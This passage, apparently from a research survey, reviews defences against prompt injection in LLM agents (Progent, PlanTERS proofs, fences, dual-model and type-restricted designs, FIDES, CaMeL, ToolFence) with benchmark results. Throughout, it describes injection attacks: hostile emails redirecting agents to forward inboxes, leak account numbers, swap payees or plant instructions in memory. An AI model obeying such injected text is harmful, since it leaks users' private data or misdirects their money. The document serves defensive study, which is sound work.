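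2. The updating model proposes P₂, which adds tools for reading email, looking up the user's Slack details and sending Slack messages. P₂ allows calls that P₁ refused, so the solver classes it as an expansion. It takes effect only after approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack handle, which is "alice". The model proposes P₃, which allows Slack messages to that handle only. The solver classes this as a narrowing, and Progent applies it at once.
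4. The agent reads the 20 most recent emails, one of which carries an injection aimed at forwarding the inbox to an outsider. If the updating model recognises the attack, the policy stays as it was. If the injection fools the model into proposing permission to send email, the solver detects an expansion, and the approver can reject it.
5. The agent, still under the influence of the injection, tries to send the inbox to the outsider. No rule allows it to send email, so Progent refuses. The agent then posts the summary to Slack, which P₃ allows, and completes the task.

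Progent stops the attack in this example without having to recognise the injection. But the legitimate expansion in step 2 and the malicious one in step 4 both originate in emails, and the solver cannot tell which is legitimate. It can only ensure that neither takes effect unnoticed. The policy also doesn't restrict the text of the Slack message, so a hostile email could still influence the summary's contents.

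In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) object that Progent's updates may loosen its limits. The model that makes these updates reads untrusted tool results, and they argue that its resistance to hostile instructions depends on careful prompting. They recommend that a separate model assess each update in isolation. They appear to have reviewed an earlier version of Progent, since they describe components that the current Progent paper doesn't mention, such as a type checker for policies.

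The solver check largely answers this objection. An injection can still mislead the updating model, but the resulting expansion needs approval however convincing the injection was. A second language model would give weaker protection, because an attacker might fool it too. But the solver check does not solve the problem if whoever approves expansions accepts all of them, which Progent's settings permit.

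### Results on AgentDojo and ASB

AgentDojo (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark for prompt injection against agents. It simulates four settings: a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service, and an office with email, calendars and shared files. The agent works through a full loop of tool calls that change the state of the simulation, so the benchmark can score both whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Each user task is paired with each attacker goal in the same setting. The bank, for example, has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, which make 144 cases (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026, *AutoDojo*). The whole benchmark has 97 user tasks and 629 cases (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*).

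The Agent Security Bench (ASB), by Zhang and colleagues, covers ten kinds of agent and five attack templates. In the tests of Progent, ASB's injections also reached the agent through the environment. Some of the attacks use tools that closely resemble the ones the task needs, which makes the benchmark a hard test for rules about tools.

Shi and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 70.3% on ASB without a defence, compared with 1.0% and 3.9% with Progent. The agents completed about as many user tasks with Progent as without it. Both the agent and the model that wrote the policies were GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded. When other models wrote the policies, the attack success rate on AgentDojo stayed below 5%. Progent also helped agents that were already more resistant. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, it lowered the rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

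Most of the benefit in these results came from the first policy, not the solver check. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so nothing stopped the updating model from widening the policy. When they kept the first policy fixed for the whole task, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. This suggests that a model that has read only the user's request can usually work out which calls the task needs, and that the attackers' goals in AgentDojo usually require other calls.

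Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools and seemed relevant to the task, so the model writing the policy allowed them. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have identified these tools either without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write the rules by hand, the attack success rate fell to 0%, which suggests that the earlier attacks succeeded because the policy allowed them, not because Progent failed to enforce it.

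Shi and colleagues also left two AgentDojo attacks out of the test. In both, the attacker tries to steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. The agent books it with the same tool and the same kind of arguments as any other hotel, so a policy that permits the task also permits the attack. They consider this outside Progent's scope, which is reasonable, so the 1.0% result doesn't cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

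### Attacks adapted to the defence

The benchmarks' attacks were not designed to defeat Progent, which matters because Nasr and colleagues broke most of twelve other defences with attacks designed for them. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack on the model that updates the policy, again with every expansion approved, and found that attacks succeeded only marginally more often.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools for agents, repeated this test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack aimed at the policy-updating model had a lower success rate, 2.6%. But that attack was disguised as a harmless step, which may also have made the agent less likely to follow it, so the low rate may reflect a weak attack. Narisetty and colleagues call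 the result one small data point. The test used only eight user tasks from each of three settings, and in the office setting no attack succeeded even without a defence.

Ma and colleagues ran a harder test, using an automated attacker that adapts its injections to the defended agent. Against GPT-4o-mini on three of AgentDojo's four settings, the attacker succeeded in 52.4% of cases with no defence and 7.7% (about 30 of 389) with Progent. It had practised against a cheaper policy-writing model than the one in the final test, so it might have done better if it had practised against the final one. Against PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspicious sentences from tool results, the same attacker succeeded in 28.0% of cases, compared with 0.0% for a fixed attack.

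These results support the case for enforcing limits in code. Rewording an injection can get it past a filter, but it doesn't add a permission to the policy. To beat Progent, an attacker must achieve the goal through calls the policy already allows or get the policy changed. A language model makes those changes, which is why researchers have attacked that part of Progent. The evidence is still limited because none of these tests had skilled human attackers try to beat Progent, whereas Nasr and colleagues tested other defences that way.

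### The cost in completed tasks

A policy can also lower the attack success rate by stopping the agent from doing its work. Ma and colleagues found that, when there was no attack, Progent reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. They also tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 more open-ended tasks in software development, shopping and daily life. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of these tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 36.7%. With Progent, attacks rarely succeeded, but each model completed less than 7% of the tasks.

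Some requests don't contain enough information for a tight policy. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. A request to change an address may specify everything, a request to pay a bill leaves the amount and payee to the bill, and a request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves even the choice of action open. With no defence, a fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases where the user had specified everything and 87.5% of cases where the action was open. Progent kept the rate at or below 11% in every group. On many of the open tasks, its policy blocked the attack by allowing only tools that read data, which also prevents the agent from carrying out any legitimate items on the list. Tasks that leave the action open can't fully explain the losses on AgentDyn, because they make up only 12 of its 60 tasks.

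The results probably also depend on which model writes the rules. When Narisetty and colleagues had a small model write them, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The check itself takes very little computing, but drafting and revising the rules takes much more.

### Where rules over tool calls fall short

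Progent checks an agent's tool calls but not the text it writes to the user. A hostile email could therefore make the inbox agent's summary misleading without causing a forbidden call. An agent's text can also reveal protected information that its tools did not return. Millstone and colleagues tested a proxy that removes protected data from tool results before the model sees them. In 4 of 1,065 trials, the agent's answer still contained a protected email address, which the agent had worked out from a person's name and the company's usual address format.

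Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* that Progent and similar systems mostly judge one interaction between an agent and a tool at a time, and so overlook risks that arise over several rounds of conversation or between several agents. The criticism is fair for a rule that allows messages to Alice, for example, since the rule applies in the same way whatever the agent has read. It is less convincing for groups of agents, because Shi and colleagues placed a single policy around a coordinator and six specialised agents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded.

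Rules also work only when a call shows what it will do. A call to a payment tool contains an amount and a recipient, and a rule can restrict both. But an agent that operates a web browser may have only tools for clicking and typing. A click at a given point on the screen might open a message or delete an account, depending on what the page shows at that moment, so a rule based on the coordinates alone isn't useful. Security researchers call this a semantic gap, meaning that the information the rule needs isn't available at the point where the program can intervene.

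Shi and colleagues accept that Progent doesn't work for such agents, and suggest that future policies might confine clicks to one region of the screen. That would keep an agent inside a certain application but wouldn't control what it does there. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents by Christodorescu and colleagues, takes a more promising approach. It applies its rules to the requests that the browser must send to a website before a click can change anything there. These requests identify the operation much more clearly than clicks do. The rules use information from the website's developers about what each request does, so ceLLMate depends on their cooperation. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to derive such rules from a user's instructions in ordinary language.

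The same reasoning applies to ordinary tools. Blocking one tool does not stop an agent from causing the same effect through another, so *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules should cover effects and not just individual calls.

Millstone and colleagues, from the data company Redpanda, tested a proxy that translates each tool call into a description of an operation on a particular resource, such as updating one issue in a tracker, and applies its rules to that description. It can also narrow a request before passing it on. The researchers ran it with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, on simulated versions of the business systems Jira and ServiceNow. The agents already had written rules in their prompts. They caused a forbidden change in 5.5% of trials without the proxy and in none with it.

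With the proxy in place, the share of tasks the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, as judged by another language model. Part of that fall was intended, because 12 of the 71 tasks needed operations that the policy refused or held for a decision, and the agents fulfilled none of those. Their success rate was 90.0% on the five tasks whose calls the proxy passed unchanged, and 71.7% on the 54 where it altered the request or the response. The researchers chose tasks where the policy would usually have to act, so the overall fall doesn't measure how much everyday work such rules would block.

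## What can be proved about withdrawing tools during a session?

A monitor can withdraw tools as soon as untrusted text enters the agent's context, rather than apply the same rules throughout a session. This kind of policy is simple enough for a mathematical proof. A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, not just those included in a benchmark, so its value depends on how well the assumptions match real agents.

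*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) develops PlanTERS (Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security), a framework for such proofs. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, has verified the framework's theorems.

### An agent and its reference

PlanTERS covers agents that settle on a plan before they read anything an attacker could have written, which *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) calls the plan-then-execute pattern. A planner turns the user's request into a series of tool calls, and the agent then carries them out, using the language model for steps such as summarising an email. Hostile text arrives too late to change the plan. But in PlanTERS the model may still follow an instruction in its context and make a call outside the plan.

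Dongol compares this agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both run the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted text. It still reads that text as data, so it can summarise a hostile email. If an attacker can learn something from the real agent that no attacker could learn from the reference agent, the injection must have caused the leak.

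The idea comes from processor security. To save time, processors guess which instructions will come next and run them early, and attacks such as Spectre recover secrets from the traces of wrong guesses. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) treats a program as free of such leaks if the processor's guessing never lets an observer tell apart two starting states that they couldn't tell apart otherwise. In PlanTERS, an obeyed injection takes the place of the wrong guess.

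### Why noninterference is too strict

The classical standard for keeping secrets, noninterference, needs no reference agent. For a run r of the agent, let Act(r) be the untrusted text that the attacker supplies, and let Obs(r) be the tool calls that the attacker can see, such as messages to the attacker's address. Noninterference requires that, for all runs r₁ and r₂,

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) ⇒ Obs(r₁) = Obs(r₂).

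If the attacker supplies the same text in two runs, the attacker must see the same calls in both, even when the user's private data differ. A pair of runs that breaks this rule is a leak.

If Alice wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, the assistant violates noninterference by doing so, because two runs with the same request but different calendars produce different replies. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) also consider noninterference too restrictive, arguing that it would essentially stop an agent from calling any tool with publicly visible effects after a tool that may read confidential data.

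Allowing exceptions makes noninterference more practical, but attackers can exploit them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a form of noninterference for agent programs that check labels on data before each sensitive action. The guarantee is unconditional only if the program never marks untrusted data as trusted. The two attacks that succeeded in the tests both relied on a program that did this. *PACE* (2026), which describes a defence for agents whose model picks each call, uses noninterference as a standard for comparison and doesn't claim to achieve it.

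A designer could instead write a policy listing what the agent may disclose, but each task would need its own list, and the list wouldn't show what an injection adds to the disclosure the task already involves.

### Relative security

Relative security uses the task itself as the disclosure policy. An agent is relatively secure if each of its leaks is also a leak of the reference agent. Let Sec(r) be the private data that the plan reads from trusted sources during run r. Whenever two runs r₁ and r₂ of the real agent satisfy

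Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂),

there must be two runs v₁ and v₂ of the reference that satisfy

Sec(v₁) = Sec(r₁), Sec(v₂) = Sec(r₂), Act(v₁) = Act(v₂) and Obs(v₁) ≠ Obs(v₂).

Each reference run must also start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the run it matches, but the attacker's text may differ because the definition doesn't require Act(v₁) to equal Act(r₁). Suppose an email that isn't a meeting request tells Alice's assistant to send her calendar, and the assistant does so. The assistant still passes the test, because a genuine meeting request would have made the reference send the same calendar. If the assistant also holds a password-reset code and an injection makes it send the code, it fails, because no email makes the reference do that.

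Allowing a different text also makes the definition too lenient in some cases. Suppose the reference reads a guess from the attacker and replies only whether it matches a secret, while an injection makes the real agent send the whole secret. For any two possible secrets, some guess makes the reference's replies differ, so the agent satisfies the definition even though an attacker learns only one yes or no from each run of the reference. Dongol therefore also defines uniform relative security, which the agent does not satisfy. This definition requires a fixed rule, chosen without knowledge of the secrets, for translating the attacker's text into text for the reference.

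Relative security makes an agent easier to audit. Suppose an engineer shows that the plan, when run as intended, reveals nothing beyond the calendar. If the agent is relatively secure, the same limit holds when the agent is under attack, so the engineer doesn't have to analyse injections separately.

### The summariser with and without a fence

Suppose Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent plans to look up her account number, read the email and show her a summary. The monitor keeps a set of available tools, which at first contains tools for reading the inbox and fetching web pages. The plan doesn't involve fetching a page, but the email contains an instruction for the model to fetch one from the attacker's site with the account number in the URL.

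1. The agent reads the account number from a trusted source.
2. The agent asks to read the email. The monitor allows this, and the email enters the context.
3. The model obeys the email, so the agent asks for the attacker's page before it writes the summary. The monitor allows this too, because the fetching tool is still available.

Two runs with the same email and different account numbers therefore send different requests to the attacker's site. The reference sends no request in either case, so the agent isn't relatively secure.

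A fence makes the monitor withdraw certain tools when the agent reads untrusted text. If the fence covers the fetching tool, the monitor withdraws it at step 2. The model still follows the email's instructions at step 3, but the monitor blocks the call and the attacker sees nothing. The agent then writes the summary as planned.

The leak requires both the inbox tool and the fetching tool. The summariser is relatively secure with only one of them, which fits OpenAI's analysis of sources and sinks. The fence lets the agent start with both but withdraws the fetching tool once the agent has read a stranger's text.

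### Where the lock has to go

The plan can also call a lock that makes the monitor withdraw the sending tool for the rest of the run. If the plan reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and then calls the lock, an injected call can send the secret before the lock takes effect.

If the lock comes after the agent reads the email but before it reads the secret, the agent can no longer send messages by the time it has the secret. But an injected call can still run before the lock and send whatever the agent already has in memory, such as data from an earlier session. To prevent this too, the lock must come before the first untrusted read.

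Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises developers that within one session an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. The guideline lets an agent switch from one pair to another during a session. For example, it can browse the web first and then lose its means of communication when it turns to internal systems. Because the agent can communicate externally while it browses, this is safe only if it has nothing private in memory at that stage. The browsing agent in Meta's example still has the user's initial prompt, which may contain private details.

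### The fence theorem

The fence theorem extends the result for the summariser to every plan. Let R be the set of tools that the monitor withdraws when the agent reads untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if

- R contains every tool that an injection can call, and
- no trusted input restores a tool in R.

The theorem doesn't depend on the wording of the attack, because PlanTERS assumes a worst-case model. The attacker decides which texts the model treats as instructions, which tool each one calls and how to compute the arguments. Those arguments may include any secret in the agent's memory. Marking untrusted text so that the model will ignore it offers no protection under this assumption, because the attacker can make the model treat marked text as instructions too.

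The proof relies on a condition that holds at every step:

the context contains untrusted text ⇒ no tool in R is available.

The condition holds at the start because the context is empty. Untrusted text can enter only through a read that the monitor allows, and that read permanently withdraws the tools in R. So every injected call is for a tool that is no longer available, and refusing it changes neither the agent's memory nor the monitor's state. The reference agent waits during the refused calls, and then both agents continue the plan from the same point. Each run of the real agent therefore has a matching reference run in which the attacker supplies the same text and sees the same calls. This result is stronger than relative security requires, and it also establishes the uniform version.

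The theorem assumes that each injection is a single call made before the plan's next step. An injection that acts as a longer program can cause a leak without calling any withdrawn tool. In one of Dongol's cases, the plan sends an email's text back to its sender, so the fence has to leave the sending tool available. The injected program replaces the stored text with a secret, which the plan then sends. A sandbox that discards the program's changes prevents this, but the fence must then also cover the program's reads, because someone who runs a web server can see which page an agent requests.

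The theorem also assumes that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, so the timing can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses. Real models do react to refusals, and Progent by default gives the model the reason for each refusal. Dongol leaves such models to future work.

### Approving a tool and approving a call

A fence doesn't suit a conversation in which the agent has to read an email and then answer it. Suppose Alice approves each reply first, and her approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message. An injected call made between the approval and the planned reply can then send private data to the attacker. It also uses up the approval, so the monitor refuses the reply Alice wanted. A limit of one message per run has the same weakness, unless the agent sends its message before reading any untrusted text.

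Approving the exact call is much safer. The monitor allows one message containing exactly the text Alice approved, so an injected call succeeds only if it sends that text. The recipient gets the approved reply and nothing else. Dongol proves this for every injection that uses the sending tool, provided the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever. The proof doesn't cover whether people read what they approve.

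The timing of the reply can still reveal whether a private value equals the approved reply. Suppose an injected call tries to send a private value s. If s differs from the approved reply, the monitor refuses the call and the reply goes out at its planned step. If s equals the reply, the call succeeds and the reply goes out one step early. An attacker who can time messages can therefore distinguish the two cases. This reveals almost nothing about a long key, because Alice's reply will hardly ever match it, but it could matter for a secret with only a few possible values.

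The security proof for exact approval therefore applies only to an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The fence theorem has the same restriction. A version that includes timing holds if the order of steps in the plan doesn't depend on the secrets.

### When a fresh session may restore tools

An agent that handles one email after another eventually needs its withdrawn tools back. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent reads a private report from Alice and then an untrusted email, and repeats this every day. If the agent regains the sending tool with each new report, the previous day's email is still in its context. The model can then obey that email and send the new report to the attacker.

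A fresh session avoids this by emptying the context before it restores the tools. Dongol proves that a fence is relatively secure for every plan if it restores tools only in this way. For a loop that never ends, the proof again requires that the model doesn't obey injections forever, because otherwise the plan might never reach its next step.

The session must clear everything that the model retains from untrusted text, including anything outside the visible conversation. Dongol models an attack on ChatGPT, reported in 2024, in which outside content got ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory. ChatGPT loaded this memory into later conversations, and the instruction made it leak the user's messages through image requests. In Dongol's model, the leak occurs because loading the memory doesn't trigger the fence. The repair is to treat the memory as untrusted text, so that loading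 it withdraws the tools for fetching images and writing to memory. The drawback is that a session that begins by loading the memory loses those tools immediately.

Meta also lets an agent start a new session, which it describes as a fresh context window, when the agent needs all three properties. If the agent has long-term memory, a fresh context window isn't enough to meet Dongol's requirement. The plan may still keep stored values between sessions, as long as it uses them only as data and doesn't put them back into the model's context.

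### What the deployment must guarantee

The theorems apply only if the software around the model meets seven assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | A trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model can't skip or alter its steps | The model makes the planned calls itself and can redirect them |
| Complete mediation | Every tool call and every read of untrusted text goes to the monitor first, and the monitor handles them one by one | A browser outside the monitor's control, or parallel calls that the monitor doesn't put in order |
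| Mediated reads | Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor allows the read | The host loads the text first and checks afterwards |
| Silent denials | A refused call has no effect that the attacker can see | A visible error message or a public log |
| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Displaying a reply loads an image from the attacker's server |
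| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted text | Long-term memory carries text into the next session |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to the sources that the plan trusts | A supposedly trusted calendar accepts invitations from outsiders |

Some of these are realistic. *SPA* (2026) describes a system in which a deterministic interpreter follows a plan exactly, while the model that processes untrusted text has no tools. The software that runs AgentDojo's tests executes every call itself, so it can provide complete mediation and mediated reads.

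A refused tool call can reveal private information, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a private setting determines whether Alice's agent may use a certain internal tool, and an injection makes the agent try it. An attacker who sees an error message showing that the monitor refused the call learns the setting, even though the call did nothing.

Anthropic's February exercise would have violated the assumption of trusted channels, because the user's request came from the attacker. A planner would have included the theft in its plan. The reference agent would have run the same plan and sent out the same credentials, so the theft would not have counted as a violation of relative security.

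A malicious outside MCP server can also hide instructions in the tool descriptions that the model reads when the session starts, so the fence must take effect before the agent has done any work. Dongol shows that withdrawing only the malicious server's tools isn't enough, because that server's descriptions can tell the model to misuse a tool from another server.

### What the proofs leave out

Relative security is about leaks, so it doesn't cover harmful actions that reveal nothing, such as the resignation email that OpenAI's test attack made Atlas send. In AgentDojo's bank, a bill can tell the agent to make an extra payment to the attacker. The payment reveals only what the attacker already knew, so the agent can make it and still satisfy relative security.

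*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), a follow-up paper from later in November, addresses this gap by defining relative integrity, which concerns what the agent does. If untrusted text can change the agent's actions, the reference must be able to produce the same sequence of trusted inputs and actions when given some other untrusted text. An agent that obeys an instruction to make a second payment fails this test, because the reference pays only once. The fence theorem extends to relative integrity, so a fence also prevents injected actions that use the withdrawn tools.

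Relative integrity still holds when an injection changes the payee on an invoice, because the reference would send the same payment if the invoice had simply named the attacker as payee. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* points out that fixing the plan in advance doesn't stop an injection from manipulating the inputs to the plan's calls.

An agent can satisfy both relative security and relative integrity and still be insecure. Suppose a support agent asks its model whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and releases the order details if the model says yes. A hostile email persuades the model to say yes without the credential. The agent still satisfies relative security because the reference already confirms whether a credential is correct, and relative integrity because an honest customer receives the same reply. Dongol therefore adds relative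 robustness, which requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. The support agent fails this requirement. It can be fixed by having the model extract the credential from the email and ordinary code compare it with the correct one.

Neither paper covers tools whose reply an attacker can choose after seeing the call. For example, an attacker who runs a search engine sees the query, which may contain the user's data, and can tailor the results to the query. In PlanTERS, a call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, and outside content arrives through separate reads. This separation is a substantial simplification, because many useful tools answer a query directly.

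The largest exclusion is the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each call after reading the previous result. Such an agent has no plan fixed in advance, so there is no reference to compare it with. A monitor can still withdraw its tools, and no injected text can then make the agent use them. But the theorem does not cover what the agent might reveal or do with its remaining tools.

### The cost in completed tasks

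A monitor that refuses every call would make any agent relatively secure. The definition doesn't account for the lost usefulness, because the reference runs under the same monitor and can't do anything either. Developers therefore have to measure separately how many tasks the agent can still complete.

Costa and colleagues tested a policy much like a fence on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o choosing every call. The policy blocked consequential calls, such as bank transfers, once untrusted data had entered the conversation. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack. The last column gives the share of tasks whose correct calls or final answer depend on the data the tools return.

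| Setting | No policy | With policy | Tasks that depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 10.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 42.9% |

In a separate test, 152 attacks succeeded without the policy and none succeeded with it. The policy didn't hurt performance on the travel tasks because many of them use tools that it still allowed after an untrusted read, as long as no confidential data leaked. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted only if an attack in the benchmark used it. Real attackers could use other fields, and a policy that also covered those might block more work.

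The office results suggest that planning ahead could recover some of the loss. Only 5% of those tasks depend on the data, so a planner could choose the calls for the rest before the agent reads anything. PlanTERS also allows a plan to branch, such as adding a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting. But a plan can't cover in advance a to-do list whose entries could contain any request.

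But a fence also blocks planned calls. An agent that has to read a bill before paying it loses the payment tool when it learns the amount. In the follow-up paper, Dongol suggests a narrower rule that permits payments only to the user's known billers. The agent can then pay the bill. An injection can't send money to a stranger, but it can still cause a second payment to a known biller.

A task that must send something after reading can also use a fresh session. The plan reads the email, stores a summary, starts a new session that restores the sending tool, and sends the summary. The fence theorem covers this plan, but only because it assumes that an injection can add a call but can't corrupt the summary. A hostile email could get a real model to copy private data into the summary. In an example from Dongol, a plan uses a model without tools to draft a reply from Alice's private notes and an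 email. The email makes the model quote the notes, and the plan then sends them to the attacker through a call it already included.

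## Can tracking where data came from stop misuse of a permitted tool?

An attacker who can't make an agent use a forbidden tool may still choose what a permitted tool does. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking. The agent uses a tool that its task needs, but the attacker has chosen a sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay 100 dollars to the recipient named in a certain bill. The agent needs one tool to read files and another to send money, so any list of permitted tools must include both. While working, the agent reads a stranger's message that gives a different bank account. If the model follows the message, it requests a payment of the right amount with the right tool, but to the wrong account. The host sends the money because the payment tool is on the list. One of Progent's argument rules could catch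 this if the user had stated the account, but the account appears only in the bill.

Li and colleagues compared the tool calls needed for the user task and for the attack in each of AgentDojo's 629 cases. In 524 cases the attack needed an extra tool, in 85 it needed only tools the task already used, and in 20 it had no comparable harmful call. Attacks that needed only the task's own tools were most common in the banking tasks, at 42 of 144 cases. A list that permitted exactly the tools each task needs would stop most of the benchmark's attacks but none of those 85, so a defense can have a low average attack success rate and still have this weakness.

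### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and calls tools, but never reads text from outside. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. To summarise an email, they would proceed as follows:

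1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

An injection in the email can spoil the summary, but it can't make the privileged model call a tool, because that model never reads the email or anything derived from it.

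This dual-model pattern protects the choice of tool but not the contents of the variables. In the payment example, the quarantined model would extract the account number, and the privileged model would pass it to the payment tool without seeing it. If the quarantined model reads the stranger's message along with the bill, the attacker may still choose where the money goes.

The pattern also rules out tasks in which outside text determines the next step. Willison allows one exception. The quarantined model may sort text into fixed categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them. He called his proposal "pretty bad", partly because it makes an assistant much harder to build and because a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model removes the protection.

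### Letting only certain types of data through

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, widen Willison's exception. Their quarantined agent may send the privileged agent numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance, but not free text. None of the permitted types can express an instruction written by the attacker, so an injection cannot reach the privileged agent. They call this type-directed privilege separation.

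One test case is an agent that repairs software from bug reports, which strangers can write. Under the dual-model pattern, the privileged model could not read a report, so it wouldn't know what to fix. In the new design, the quarantined agent reads the report, searches a read-only copy of the code, and outputs the number of a file and the numbers of the faulty lines. Ordinary code checks the format and adds constraints, such as a maximum size for the repair. The privileged agent then opens the file, edits it near those lines and runs the project's tests, without reading the report. It does read the project's code, so the protection depends on nobody having hidden an injection there.

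Jacob and colleagues compared each of three agents with an undefended version. The bug-fixing agent used Claude Sonnet 4 and the other two used GPT-4o.

| Agent | What the privileged agent learns from outside text | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Scores for how relevant and favourable the reviews are | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
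| Scheduling meetings | Time slots that the other person suggested | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing bugs | A file number and line numbers | 94.3% | 0% | 49.7% | 14.6% |

A time slot contains nearly everything the scheduling agent needs for its next step, but a line number shows only where a bug is, not what the program should do instead. That missing information probably explains most of the loss in the last row. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the loss, because the defended agent's 14.6% comes from runs with an injection in the report, and the injection may have misled the quarantined agent about where to look.

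Restricting the type of a value doesn't make the value correct. A hostile bug report can still send the privileged agent to the wrong file. An attacker's account number has the same type as the real one, so it would also pass the type check. To tell them apart, the host has to track where each number came from.

### Labelling each value with its origin

The wording of a text can't establish who wrote it. In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) prove this with two imaginary runs in which an agent reads exactly the same document. In one run, the document's author has permission for the action it leads to, and in the other, the author is an attacker without permission. A fixed check that considers only the user's request and what the model can read must give the same answer both times, so it either allows the attack or blocks legitimate work. The system therefore needs a record of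 who wrote the document that comes from outside the model.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds such records to the dual-model pattern. As Li and colleagues describe it, the privileged model translates the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, which a special interpreter runs. The interpreter labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and carries those labels over to anything computed from it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. In the payment example, a policy could require the account number to come from the named bill, so the stranger's number would fail the check.

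FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop. It labels each value as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When the agent combines two values x and y, the result is trusted only if both are, and

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. FIDES can then refuse to send that text to Ann.

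When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model's context stays trusted, so the agent keeps the tools that a fence would remove after an untrusted read. A policy can require that a message's recipient be trusted but allow the message to come from a web page. It can also depend on the data's type, for instance accepting an untrusted yes or no but rejecting untrusted text.

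Hiding data in variables recovers some of the usefulness that an agent loses under a restrictive policy. With GPT-4o and the policy switched on, FIDES completed 59.0% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 52.5% of its bank tasks and 47.6% of its Slack tasks. These rates are well above those of a simpler agent that reads everything directly under such a policy, but well below those of an unrestricted agent. On the travel tasks, FIDES completed 41.0%, fewer than the simpler agent, partly because GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

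AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that none was real. With the policy switched off, 21 attacks succeeded because the model could open the variables and read the injections inside. But Costa and colleagues report that the policies in these tests did not check tool arguments, so the result is little evidence of how FIDES would handle an attacker who corrupts a value inside a variable.

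### ToolFence: a source for every sensitive argument

ToolFence also keeps the ordinary agent loop, but it decides in advance where each sensitive argument must come from.

1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, an isolated language model turns the user's request into a list of permissions. It also reads descriptions of the tools that the operator has reviewed. Each permission names a tool, the kind of effect it has, how often the agent may use it and a rule for each argument.
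2. A rule can demand an exact value from the user's request or from a record the host trusts. Alternatively, it can demand a value that a named tool returned during the current session. The agent may choose other arguments freely if they aren't sensitive.
3. For each call, ordinary code checks the tool, the arguments, the stage of the task and the remaining uses. It reserves one use before the call runs, so that two identical calls can't both go through.
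4. If the list has no permission for a call, another isolated model judges whether the user's request justifies one. If it approves, the code adds the permission, and the agent must propose the call again.

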